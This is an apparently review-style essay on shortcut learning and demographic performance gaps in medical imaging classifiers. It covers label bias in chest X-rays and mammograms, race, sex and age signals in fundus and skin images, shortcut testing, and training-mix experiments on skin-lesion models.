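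This fits the theory, but disease is also far more common in the X-ray datasets. In CheXpert, 91% of images of women have a disease label, compared with 12% in HAM10000. Mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients therefore made roughly 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels wrong in the X-ray pairs, but only 3% to 8% in the skin and eye pairs. Accuracy had much less room to fall in the pairs with low separability. Jones and colleagues mention that the share of wrong labels was small there, but their experiment can't distinguish the effect of that share from the effect of separability.

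Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one dataset and one task, telling dense from fatty breast tissue on mammograms. They first grouped the images by machine manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00). Then they split the same images into three random groups, which no network could tell apart (AUC 0.50). In one group at a time, they mislabelled 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories.

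When the wrong labels affected images from Fujifilm machines, which took 2.7% of the images, sensitivity on those images fell from 92% to 75%. It fell by less than one percentage point on images from the other two manufacturers. When the wrong labels affected a random group, sensitivity in all three groups stayed at about 91% if the threshold had been set on correct labels, but dropped to 83% if it had been set on equally faulty labels.

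The largest drop came when the wrong labels affected Hologic machines, which took 89% of the images. Sensitivity on Hologic images was 90% when the threshold was set on correct labels and 52% when it was set on faulty ones. So who is harmed depends on the size of the group and the quality of the labels used to set the threshold, as well as on separability. A hospital could improve those labels by having experts recheck a modest number of images.

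### What fundus photographs give away

Studies much larger than PAPILA show that fundus photographs reveal a person's sex. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. Its networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.87 from a single photograph and 0.94 from all of a person's photographs. The paper also cites earlier work by Poplin and colleagues, who reached 0.97 on British and American data. PAPILA's AUC of 0.642 is therefore far below what is possible with fundus photographs.

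The signal for sex seems to come mainly from the optic disc. Heat maps of the networks' attention centred on the disc, and the AUC was only 0.69 on 649 photographs that didn't include it. How well the networks distinguished men from women also varied with age and ethnicity. With all of a person's photographs, the AUC was 0.96 for people aged 40 to 65 and 0.90 for older people. With single photographs centred on the disc, it was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. A shortcut based on sex could therefore work better in some groups than in others.

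Predicting age from retinal images has become a common research tool. Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models*, describe the difference between a person's predicted and actual age as an emerging marker of disease. Physical changes in the retina help explain why such predictions work. *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning* found that retinal vessels become less complex and more twisted with age in healthy participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

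The evidence on race is the most striking. Pigment colours the back of the eye, so it's no surprise that colour photographs reveal race to some degree. Some developers have therefore replaced the photograph with a vessel map, a grey image in which another network has traced only the arteries and veins. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, tested whether this removes the information. They used 4,095 photographs of 245 premature babies, 94 of them Black and 151 white, whom doctors had screened for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The preprint, *Not Color Blind* (2021), gives AUCs for predicting race from ever sparser versions of the images:

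| Image given to the network | AUC per image | AUC per baby |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Vessel map in pure black and white | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Vessels thinned to one pixel | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Only the faintest pixels, which look black to the eye | 0.905 | 0.965 |
| Entirely black image | 0.504 | 0.500 |

Coyner and colleagues consider two explanations. Black and white babies' vessels may really differ, and the UK Biobank study found that the shape of the vessels and the optic disc varies with ethnicity in adults. Coyner and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the tracing network traces vessels differently in dark and light eyes. It was trained on images that were 93% from white babies, and it traced more vessels in their eyes.

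Coyner and colleagues' own results partly support this. When they kept only pixels to which the tracing network gave at least a 78% probability of being a vessel, the AUC per image fell from 0.959 to 0.790, so much of the signal was in faint marks that may not be vessels. But the tracing network was trained on grey images with adjusted contrast, so the researchers don't think its bias explains everything.

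The test set had only 70 babies, and the study left out Hispanic and Asian babies, whose eyes may be harder to tell apart by pigment. The near-perfect AUCs come from comparing two groups at opposite ends of the pigment range. *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images* also reports high AUCs for ethnicity, as well as for age and sex, from 1,277 photographs.

### What skin images give away

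There is less evidence for skin. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict age and sex directly from dermoscopic images in ISIC, and age was harder to predict than sex. Jones and colleagues found that sex was harder to predict than age on HAM10000.

The choice of age groups may explain the disagreement. Jones and colleagues split patients at 60. Yang and colleagues used three bands, and their network recognised patients aged 40 to 60 less well than those aged 18 to 40 or 60 to 80. This would be expected if skin changes gradually, because the middle band borders both of the others. A single figure for age also doesn't show which ages a model can tell apart. A model may distinguish a 25-year-old's skin from a 75-year-old's but be close to guessing when comparing a 55-year-old's with a 65-year-old's.

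Skin tone is easier to read than either, though its AUC of 0.891 is lower than one might expect for something visible in the picture. The line between the two groups falls between skin types III and IV, and graders can easily disagree about which of these two types a picture shows.

Diagnostic models also retain some of this information. Probes on Yang and colleagues' skin and eye models could predict both age and sex. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) gave skin-lesion models a second output that predicts sex or age.

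### Where a shortcut could operate

Based on these figures, a model could use race, sex or age as a shortcut in fundus photographs if it were trained on enough of them. A model trained only on PAPILA could hardly use sex this way, but one trained on 100,000 fundus photographs could. In skin images, the most likely shortcuts are skin tone and the difference between young and old patients. Sex is a less likely one, at least on HAM10000.

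But high separability isn't enough to produce a shortcut. Suppose that p(y | x, a) is the same for every group, so that a given image implies the same label probabilities whoever the patient is. Because the weights p(a | x) add up to 1, the average over groups is the same however the weights are divided. The first row of the invented table therefore doesn't need separate lines for separable and non-separable groups. Jones and Glocker state the condition in terms of the signs of disease and the signs of group membership in an image. A dataset is unbiased if, once the signs of disease are known, the signs of group membership add nothing to the prediction of the label.

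They name three ways the condition can fail. The disease may look different in different groups, it may be more common in one of them, or doctors may label images from the groups differently. Separability determines whether a model can act on such a difference, but it doesn't create the difference.

The experiments mostly agree. In Stanley and colleagues' study, networks could identify the manufacturer perfectly, yet with the original labels, sensitivity was between 91% and 92% for all three manufacturers. The false positive rate varied more, from 7% to 17%. Jones and colleagues also used probes to measure how much group information their disease models encoded. Models trained on deliberately wrong labels encoded more of it when the groups were more separable. Jones and colleagues found no significant link in models trained on the original labels, but with eleven pairs they could have detected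 only a strong one.

Wrong labels can also make a model encode sex more strongly. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline faces, using outlines that were too small for some of the women. As the share of women's training images with shrunken outlines rose from none to all, the distance between the average man and the average woman in the model's features grew from 7.5 to 19.0. A model that strongly encodes sex may therefore have learned from labels that were worse for one sex. Such labels could also produce a correlation between encoding and fairness gaps like the one Yang and colleagues reported, and in that case correcting the labels would be the better remedy.

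Coyner and colleagues' vessel maps reveal a baby's race almost perfectly, but the researchers also report that models using these maps to detect retinopathy of prematurity perform well in various populations.

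## How to tell a shortcut from other causes of a gap

Yang and colleagues found a correlation between how models encode age, sex or race and their fairness gaps, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. To test that directly, researchers have to change the encoding. They must first decide which uses of these attributes they object to, because some are medically appropriate.

### What counts as a shortcut

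On the strict view, a shortcut is any reliance on a feature whose link with the disease is spurious, meaning that the link holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease itself. This definition works well for objects in the picture, such as rulers and ink marks, which a classifier clearly should not rely on. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, explains that clinicians lay rulers beside the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the image predicts cancer.

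Age and sex are harder because they change the risk of many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat the influence of such an attribute as the sum of two parts, one biological and possibly useful, the other harmful. They call it a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. By this definition, a model takes a demographic shortcut if reducing its reliance on age, sex or race would narrow a stated gap between groups with little loss of diagnostic performance. The user decides how much loss counts as little. Brown and colleagues regard race as a social construct and think any use of it is likely to be a shortcut, so the two definitions nearly agree for race.

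The two definitions can give different answers in other cases. Acne, for example, mostly affects young people. Because its link with age is real, the strict view allows a model to give older patients lower scores, even if it misses every case in patients over 50. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, whether the model's use of age is a shortcut depends on how much accuracy the model gains from it and how much older patients lose.

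Whether age counts as a shortcut for detecting macular degeneration can depend on which patients the model is tested on. Suppose a researcher collects diseased retinas from 80-year-olds and healthy ones from 40-year-old volunteers. A model could do very well on this dataset from age alone, so the gain from using age is considerable and age doesn't count as a shortcut. At a clinic where everyone is about 75, that gain disappears. Brown and colleagues accept that a biologically real link can become a shortcut in this way. A test on images from the original dataset can therefore miss a shortcut.

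Breast cancer is far more common in women, so using sex improves a model's average performance in a mixed population. However, Brown and colleagues name men with breast cancer among the patients whom shortcuts are likely to harm. Using sex may still be acceptable if the harm comes from giving it too much weight, because a model can start from a lower risk for men and still respond to a visible tumour.

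The sources disagree about whether skin tone helps diagnose melanoma. *CAMEO* treats the healthy skin around a lesion as carrying no diagnostic information. Brown and colleagues note that melanoma is more common in lighter skin, so ignoring skin tone may make diagnosis worse. Suppose 5% of a clinic's light-skinned patients and 0.5% of its dark-skinned patients have melanoma, and a certain lesion appearance multiplies the odds by 50. A lesion with that appearance then has a 72% chance of being melanoma on light skin and a 20% chance on dark skin. With a referral threshold of 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would not refer the dark-skinned patient.

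If the clinic has few dark-skinned patients, ignoring skin tone would barely change its average performance, so this would also be a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition. But that would be partly because the group is small, which is an odd reason to call something a shortcut. Lowering the threshold to 10% would get both patients referred, but it wouldn't settle whether this is a shortcut.

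### Four other causes

If a skin-cancer classifier finds 90% of cancers in older patients and 75% in younger ones, at least four things other than a shortcut could have caused the gap.

Cancer may be more common in older patients. Suppose that in both age groups, 75% of patients with cancer have clear signs, 15% have faint signs and 10% have none. Because of the difference in prevalence, 60% of older patients with faint signs have cancer, compared with only 30% of younger ones. A calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5 then flags faint signs only in older patients, so it catches 90% of cancers in older patients and 75% in younger ones. The model has good reason to use age here, because age affects how likely a patient with faint signs is to have cancer.

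This cause is easy to mistake for a shortcut. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, chest X-ray models made smaller errors on older patients than on younger ones among those who were ill, and larger errors among those who were not. They take this as a sign that the models rely too much on age. But the calibrated model at the invented skin clinic shows the same pattern only because older patients there have cancer more often.

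The disease may also be harder to see in younger patients. The model might find 95% of advanced cancers and 70% of early ones. If 80% of the older patients' cancers are advanced but only 20% of the younger patients' are, it will again find 90% of cancers in older patients and 75% in younger ones. This gap can arise even if the model has no information about age. Jones and Glocker give a similar example in which inconsistent referral policies bring patients to an ultrasound scan at different stages of disease. Comparing patients at the same stage would reveal the cause.

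Sometimes the disease takes a different form in different groups. Hereditary hair loss, for example, follows different patterns in men and women. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* found that the structure of the retina differed between age groups, even among Asian women alone, and suggests that this probably makes models less fair. But these differences also make age easier to predict from the image, so the finding is equally consistent with a shortcut.

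Wrong labels can create a gap without any fault in the model. Suppose the model finds 90 of 100 cancers in each age group, but doctors have also recorded 20 harmless moles in younger patients as cancer. If the model correctly calls all 20 harmless, it appears to find only 90 of 120 cancers in that group, or 75% instead of 90%. Biopsy results would reveal the wrong labels. Jones and Glocker give the example of software that extracts labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

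Finally, the training set may contain too few younger patients. Suppose 15% of cancers take an unusual form that looks different in young and old skin. With 5,000 older and 100 younger cancer patients, the training set has 750 examples of this form in older patients and only 15 in younger ones. If the model learns to recognise the form only in older patients, and misses another 10% of cancers in both groups, it detects 90% of cancers in older patients and 75% in younger ones, as before. Adding younger patients should narrow this gap. Equal numbers don't always prevent a gap, though. Raumanns and colleagues cite an Alzheimer's classifier that performed much better on women's brain scans than on men's, although its training data were balanced by sex.

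A gap between age groups could also come from a visual feature that nobody recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) searched for groups of images on which existing models did badly. Accuracy was only 5% on one group of 738 skin-lesion images. Only 17 of them were positive, so the model must have raised at least 684 false alarms. The groups it found matched visual features of the images, not the patients' sex. If lesions of this kind were more common in older patients, the model would look unfair by age.

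Jones and Glocker argue that opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. Developers therefore need either outside information, such as how doctors assigned the labels, or to intervene on the model.

### How shortcut testing works

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing, makes a whole family of models that differ in how strongly they encode an attribute. For age and effusion, it works as follows:

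1. Train a network to detect effusion, with a second output, or "head", that predicts age from the same internal features.
2. Multiply the age head's gradient, which is the correction it passes back to those features during training, by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features better at predicting age. A negative factor reverses the correction and makes them worse. Zero gives an ordinary effusion model.
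3. Repeat this for 25 factors between −0.1 and 0.1, with five random starting points each, to get 125 models.
4. Freeze each model's features and train a new probe to predict age from them. The probe's average error, in years, measures the encoding.
5. Measure each model's AUC and its unfairness by age, and discard models with an AUC below 0.8.
6. Calculate the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between encoding and unfairness across the remaining models.

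Brown and colleagues measure unfairness with a quantity called separation, which avoids the need to choose age bands. They fit one logistic curve of the chance of a positive result against age for patients who have the disease, and another for patients who don't. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether they rise or fall. If it is *s*, they put the change in performance over ten years of age at e^(10*s*) − 1, so a separation of 0.01 means 10.5% per decade. Strictly, this is a change in the odds, so an increase of 10.5% would raise a sensitivity of 80% to only about 81.6%.

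The sign of the correlation that indicates a shortcut depends on how encoding is measured. For age, the measure is the error in predicting age, which is larger when encoding is weaker. If encoding age makes models unfair, the models with the smallest age errors will have the largest separation, meaning they are the least fair, so a negative rho indicates a shortcut. For race, Brown and colleagues measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, which is higher when encoding is stronger, so a positive rho indicates a shortcut.

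They also checked the method on handwritten digits with a small red or green square added to each image. The model had to say whether the digit was below 5, and the square's colour served as the sensitive attribute. The test indicated a shortcut in 3 of 50 runs when colour and digit were only weakly linked, about as many as chance would produce, and in all 50 when the link was strong. The method may still miss weaker shortcuts.

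### Results on chest X-rays

Brown and colleagues trained effusion models on the NIH collection in three versions. One was the original. For the others, they dropped some patients to make the age difference between patients with and without effusion larger ("biased") or to remove it ("balanced"). The preprint, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), gives the details. AUC and separation are for ordinary models without an age head:

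| Training data | Age difference (years) | AUC | Separation | Rho | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The test detected a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data, as a working test should. The higher AUC on the biased data was misleading, because those models did worse on the other versions of the test set.

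How strongly a model encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, predicting it with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, separation (how much performance differed with age) was 0.0016 with balanced training data and 0.0384 with biased data. These values correspond to performance differences of 1.6% and 47% per decade of age.

Results for other labels on the original data were less consistent. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), how strongly a model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. For "Abnormal", the opposite of "No Finding", models that encoded age more strongly were fairer, so removing age information would have made these models worse. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models may have made too little use of age.

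Race did appear to be a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart on CheXpert (rho = 0.469, P < 0.001), and some of the fairer models had as high an AUC as the original one. But this evidence is not conclusive. The condition was more common in Black patients (19.8%) than in white patients (11.5%), so some difference in error rates was likely at a shared threshold even without a shortcut. Black patients also supplied only about 9% of the training images from the two groups, so the overall AUC would hardly have changed if ignoring race had made their risk scores less accurate. Checking calibration in each group would have been a better way to show that the fairer models lost nothing useful.

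Reversing the gradient may also damage features unrelated to age, so fairness can appear to improve only because performance falls for the better-served group. With the original effusion data, weaker encoding of age went with slightly better fairness and lower performance. With balanced data, reversal lowered performance without improving fairness, but those models had almost no unfairness to remove.

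The effect of reversal also depends on how closely the training and test patients match in age. Kurian and colleagues used the same measure of separation on MIMIC-CXR models that detect an enlarged heart. When the ages were similar, reversing the age gradient reduced the difference per decade from 32.2% to 21.7%. When the training patients were much younger than the test patients, the difference was 32.3% without reversal and 32.2% with it. The team's own method, which only discourages errors from rising or falling steadily with age, kept the difference to 23.5%.

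### The acne classifier

Brown and colleagues ran only one test on skin, using ordinary photographs from remote dermatology clinics. They trained a model on 12,027 cases from California and Hawaii to choose among 26 skin conditions and "other", then examined its results for acne, the most common condition.

Two findings pointed to an age shortcut in the acne model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and a probe on the model's features predicted age with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for always guessing the average age and 7.3 for a network trained to predict age. The acne model encoded age much more strongly than the effusion model, for which the probe's error of 11.9 years was closer to guessing (13.6) than to a dedicated network (6.4).

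The acne model was also very unfair, and missed acne considerably more often in older patients. Its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, at least five times the value for effusion. Brown and colleagues report this as a difference of up to 53% per decade, which is the fall in the odds. If they had calculated it as a rise, as they do for X-rays, it would be 113%.

But changing how strongly the models encoded age had no significant systematic effect on fairness (rho = −0.177, P = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest checking whether acne looks different in some groups, whether there are too few examples of it, and whether the labels or images are worse.

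The result is a useful counterexample. Strong encoding and a large gap in a melanoma or retinopathy model wouldn't establish a shortcut either.

However, the acne result is weak evidence that there was no shortcut. The published correlation and P value imply about 100 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. The acne correlation of −0.177 just misses the usual cut-off for significance, but its difference from the −0.224 that just passed the cut-off and counted as a shortcut for effusion is well within chance.

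The test also had less variation to use because changing the gradient barely changed the encoding over much of the middle range of factors. The test set had 1,925 patients. If their ages were like those in the training set, only about 285 were 60 or older, and few of those would have had acne. Brown and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when some groups are small.

We also can't learn much about melanoma in dermoscopic images from ordinary photographs of acne. The experiment didn't test sex or skin tone. Its dataset is private, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on the same images.

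### Later tests

No published study appears to have used shortcut testing on fundus photographs or on a second set of skin images. The closest study is by Raumanns and colleagues, who give skin-lesion models a second output meant to either strengthen or weaken the encoding of age or sex. They compare both kinds of model with an ordinary one, rather than correlating encoding with unfairness across a wide range of settings.

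Newer tools mostly look for shortcuts in other ways. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in a free software package and tried it on chest X-rays, artificial data and photographs of faces. They formally define a shortcut as a case where a model's features still contain information about a patient's group once the diagnosis is known. This describes encoding, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model relies on the information or harms anyone.

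Three of the 13 methods that Cajas and colleagues benchmarked also reported a shortcut every time on random data that had none. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in CheXpert models, and two or three did so on MIMIC-CXR. Developers who rely on a single detector could easily get the wrong answer.

Another approach is to compare which image regions different models rely on. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train one model to predict the patient's group and another to predict the disease from data balanced between groups. They then rank the regions that matter most to each model. They suspect a shortcut if the model under test shares important regions with the group predictor and the balanced model doesn't explain the overlap. They tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and faces. The evidence is still a correlation, but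 it shows developers which parts of the image to inspect.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, extended the method to ISIC 2019, using image source as the attribute instead of age, sex or skin tone. They deliberately took most of the harmless moles from one collection, HAM10000, and most of the melanomas from another, BCN_20000. Networks could tell the two sources apart with 99% accuracy. On a balanced test set, the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of diagnosis and source was 38 percentage points for one type of network and 25 for another. Training on roughly balanced data reduced these gaps to 14 and 11 points. If the clinics behind two such collections also saw patients of different ages, a model that had learned to recognise the clinic could appear to use age.

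## Age and sex gaps in skin-lesion classifiers

The shortcut explanation assumes that error rates differ between patient groups. For skin lesions, published gaps vary widely. Yang and colleagues found gaps of less than 2 percentage points by age and by sex on dermoscopic images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Zong and colleagues found AUC gaps of 0.167 by age and 0.035 by sex on the HAM10000 dataset.

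### Two points or seventeen

The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect a gap:

| | Yang and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ISIC 2020, 32,259 images | HAM10000, 9,948 images |
| Label to predict | "No Finding" | Malignant |
| Gap | FPR | AUC, best group minus worst |
| Ages | 18 to 80, in three bands | All ages, in five bands |
| Share of images for testing | 15% | 10% |
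| Age gap | Under 2 points | 16.7 points |
| Sex gap | Under 2 points | 3.5 points |

For a skin lesion, "No Finding" presumably means benign, so the FPR is the share of malignant lesions that the model classifies as benign. As the invented clinic showed, a model's FPR can differ between groups even when its AUC does not.

The threshold may also have made the ISIC gaps look small. Yang and colleagues chose the one that maximises F1, and a model can score a high F1 by giving a very common label to nearly everyone. Fewer than 2% of the images in ISIC 2020 show a melanoma, so a model that called every lesion harmless would have an F1 of about 0.99. At this threshold, the models may miss most melanomas in every group, which would make the gap between groups small. The test set of roughly 4,800 images also has fewer than 100 melanomas, so classifying one melanoma differently changes the FPR for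 that patient's sex by about 2 points.

For the HAM10000 figures, Zong and colleagues counted melanoma, actinic keratosis (a precancerous growth) and Bowen's disease (a very early cancer) as malignant, but counted basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, as benign. A model's AUC therefore falls when it gives a basal cell carcinoma a high score. Most people with this cancer are older, so this labelling may lower the AUC especially in the older age bands.

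Some age bands also have very few malignant images. The age shares that Zong and colleagues print imply that 15.5% of all images are malignant, while their figures for men and women imply 14.45%. Three of the age shares seem to be in the wrong rows, because rearranging them makes the totals agree. The corrected shares give these numbers:

| Age | Malignant images | Expected number in a 10% test set |
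|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20–40 | 93 | 9 |
| 40–60 | 426 | 43 |
| 60–80 | 695 | 69 |
| Over 80 | 223 | 22 |

AUC can't be calculated for an age band with no malignant images. With nine malignant and about 150 benign images, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, which is about the size of the reported gap. Subtracting the worst of several such uncertain figures from the best inflates the gap further. The gap also depended on the rule for choosing among training runs. Choosing the run with the best overall performance gave the 16.7-point gap, and two rules based on each group's AUC gave 15.8 and 14.7. The same three rules gave gaps between the sexes of 3.0 to 3.5 points.

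So the two studies don't contradict each other, and neither gives a reliable size for the age gap.

### Training sets with a chosen mix of patients

Raumanns and colleagues had far more malignant images because they drew on the whole ISIC archive. Removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patient left 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant. From these they built training sets that varied in sex ratio or age mix, and they tested every model on a balanced set.

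The researchers used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to include as many malignant lesions as possible in each set, given the lesions available in each category and the ratios they wanted. For the sex experiments, every set had as many benign lesions as malignant ones, and half of each sex was under 60. A set with 75% men used all 2,206 available malignant lesions from men and 735 from women. Random sampling would only have come close to these ratios, and might have thrown away rare cases.

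Raumanns and colleagues then shrank all the sets to the size of the smallest, which left about 3,528 training images in each. They made seven sex mixes, with images from men making up 100%, 95%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 5% or 0% of the total. They repeated the process with five random seeds, and for each seed all seven mixes shared one test set of 1,264 images.

On each set, they trained an ordinary model and two models with a second output that predicts sex. One of these two, the "reinforcing" model, was meant to encode sex more strongly, and the other, the adversarial model, was meant to encode it less. In total, they trained 105 models for sex. They trained another 45 for age, using three age mixes and a second output that predicts age.

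### Sex gaps depended on the training set

With ordinary training, the models did better on men when men supplied 75% or more of the training images. When women supplied 50%, 75% or 95%, the AUC was about the same for both sexes. The models did better on women only when the training set contained no men, and that gap was smaller than the gap favoring men when it contained no women.

Oddly, the model did as well on men as on women when only about 176 training images (5%) were of men, but it did worse on women when the same number were of women. Raumanns and colleagues suggest this is because models overfit to cues specific to men, such as hair density or skin texture. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, removing hair from the images.

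It's also unclear how many of these patterns would appear again if the study were repeated. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, because they considered the study exploratory and had only five runs per setting. In a single run, each sex has about 632 test images, half of them malignant, so a difference of up to about 5 AUC points could easily be due to chance. Averaging over five runs reduces this chance variation but doesn't eliminate it.

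One result from Raumanns and colleagues suggests that chance, or some other unintended difference, played a part. When all the training patients were women, the ordinary models did better on women, but the reinforcing and adversarial models did equally well on both sexes. The second output had only one sex to predict and so could learn nothing about sex, which means something else must have removed the gap. For the adversarial models it could be the software, since they wrote those models with a different library from the other two kinds.

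According to the study's abstract, both methods narrowed or eliminated gaps in balanced and mostly female training sets, but the ordinary models had no clear gap in those sets to begin with. The ordinary models did have a gap in the mostly male sets, and neither method reduced it much. The adversarial models often performed better on men even when 75% of the training images came from women.

Raumanns and colleagues' explanation for the reinforcing models' failure is wrong, or at least incomplete. They attribute it to the models' second output, which predicts sex. With equal numbers of men and women, this output had an AUC of 0.73. With 95% men, the AUC was 0.64 and the output classified almost everyone as male, so they argue that it couldn't steer the model towards features that work for both sexes. With 95% women, the output failed just as badly (an AUC of 0.61, with almost everyone classified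 as female), but the diagnoses were about equally good for both sexes.

The experiment can't show whether models that encode sex more strongly are less fair, because Raumanns and colleagues measured the encoding only in the reinforcing models. The adversarial models may still have encoded sex well. The experiment does suggest a simpler cause, which is that the training set had too few women.

### A marketed classifier without a sex gap

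Sies and colleagues (2022) seem to have found the opposite. According to Raumanns and colleagues, Sies's team tested a skin-cancer classifier already on the market, whose training data contained more men than women. Its performance on a balanced test set did not differ significantly between the sexes.

Raumanns and colleagues think the size of the training set explains the disagreement. The marketed classifier was trained on over 150,000 dermoscopic images, more than 40 times as many as their own models. If even a third of those came from women, that would be 50,000 images, compared with 176 in the set with 95% men. On this view, the number of images from women matters more than their share of the training set.

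That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the network, the test images and probably how heavily men outnumbered women. Raumanns and colleagues couldn't test their explanation because they kept the training set the same size in their sex experiments. Someone could test it fairly easily by keeping the share of men at 75% and training on 3,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images. If the gap shrinks as the total grows, developers with large datasets have less reason to worry about an imbalance between men and women.

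### Accuracy fell with age in every mix

The age experiments used five bands and three mixes. Multiplying the shares by the size of each training set gives approximate numbers of images:

| Age | Younger mix | Balanced mix | Older mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and under | 35% (1,659) | 20% (824) | 5% (117) |
| 51–60 | 30% (1,422) | 20% (824) | 10% (235) |
| 61–70 | 20% (948) | 20% (824) | 20% (470) |
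| 71–80 | 10% (474) | 20% (824) | 30% (704) |
| 81 and over | 5% (237) | 20% (824) | 35% (822) |
| All | 4,740 | 4,120 | 2,348 |

In all three mixes, AUC was highest for patients aged 50 and under and lowest for those over 80. But with the balanced mix, the ordinary and reinforcing models did better on patients aged 71 to 80 than expected from the overall decline with age, and better than the same models trained on the younger mix.

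A shortage of older patients in the training data can't be the whole cause of the age gap, because the models still did best on the youngest patients when trained on the older mix. The youngest patients supplied only about 117 of that mix's images, a seventh as many as the over-80s.

But the older mix is also a much smaller training set, with no more images of people over 80 than the balanced mix and fewer of people aged 71 to 80. So the experiment shows the effect of training on fewer young patients, but does not show whether several thousand images of older patients would close the gap.

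Raumanns and colleagues assume that older skin makes lesions harder to read, because wrinkles, pigment changes and blood vessels hide the signs, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is the width of the youngest band, which covers five decades while the next three cover one each. Raumanns and colleagues note that its malignant lesions come mostly from patients close to 50, while its benign ones come from all ages. A model could therefore rank many of these lesions correctly just by recognising very young skin. This would raise the AUC in the youngest band even if the model read the lesions no better, and it would help much less among patients aged 71 to 80, who are close in age.

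The width of the age bands also complicates the study's evidence for an age shortcut. In the reinforcing models trained on the older mix, predicted and actual age had a correlation of 0.71 among patients aged 50 and under, and almost none within the other bands. Raumanns and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely on age. But correlations are usually higher in wider bands, where ages vary more. The second output was also trained to predict age, so the correlation is weak evidence that the diagnosis uses it.

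One could test the guess about older skin by checking whether dermatologists have the same trouble. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, did this for difficult images in general. They trained five kinds of network on ISIC 2019 and found that all five got the same images wrong far more often than expected by chance. Then six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right.

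The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong labels could explain part of this, because an image with a wrong label will look like a shared mistake. But the dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the difficult images (0.28, against 0.46 on the easy ones), which suggests that many of the difficult images are ambiguous. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or poor image quality.

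If such images are more common among older patients, a classifier will be less accurate for those patients even if it doesn't use age. Splitting a comparison like this one by age would show whether dermatologists are also less accurate for older patients. If they are, better cameras or a lower threshold for biopsy may help these patients more than a new training method.

### The same models on other images

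Raumanns and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on two outside datasets. DERM7PT has 1,011 dermoscopic images from Italy, of which about 290 show malignant lesions, but it has no age data. Their selection from PAD-UFES-20 has 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, of which 833 show malignant lesions.

AUC dropped on both DERM7PT and PAD-UFES-20. It dropped more on PAD-UFES-20, which contains smartphone photographs, as expected for models trained only on dermoscopic images. The sex gaps mostly shrank. On DERM7PT, results for men and women were similar regardless of the training mix. On PAD-UFES-20, the link between training mix and sex gap was weaker than on ISIC. On both datasets, adversarial models trained mostly on women did better on women, which they had not done on ISIC.

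The age pattern also changed on the smartphone photographs. AUC was still clearly highest for patients aged 50 and under, but the four older bands had similar results. Unlike the sex gap, the youngest band's advantage also appeared in another country and with another kind of camera. That makes it less likely to come from a quirk of the ISIC archive alone, though the youngest band covered just as wide a range of ages in this test.

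### Ink marks, rulers and coloured patches

Like rulers, the ink marks that dermatologists draw beside lesions can mislead a model. Zong and colleagues mention the ink marks as an example of a spurious correlation. Such traces of how a picture was taken, called acquisition artefacts, are shortcuts even on the strict view.

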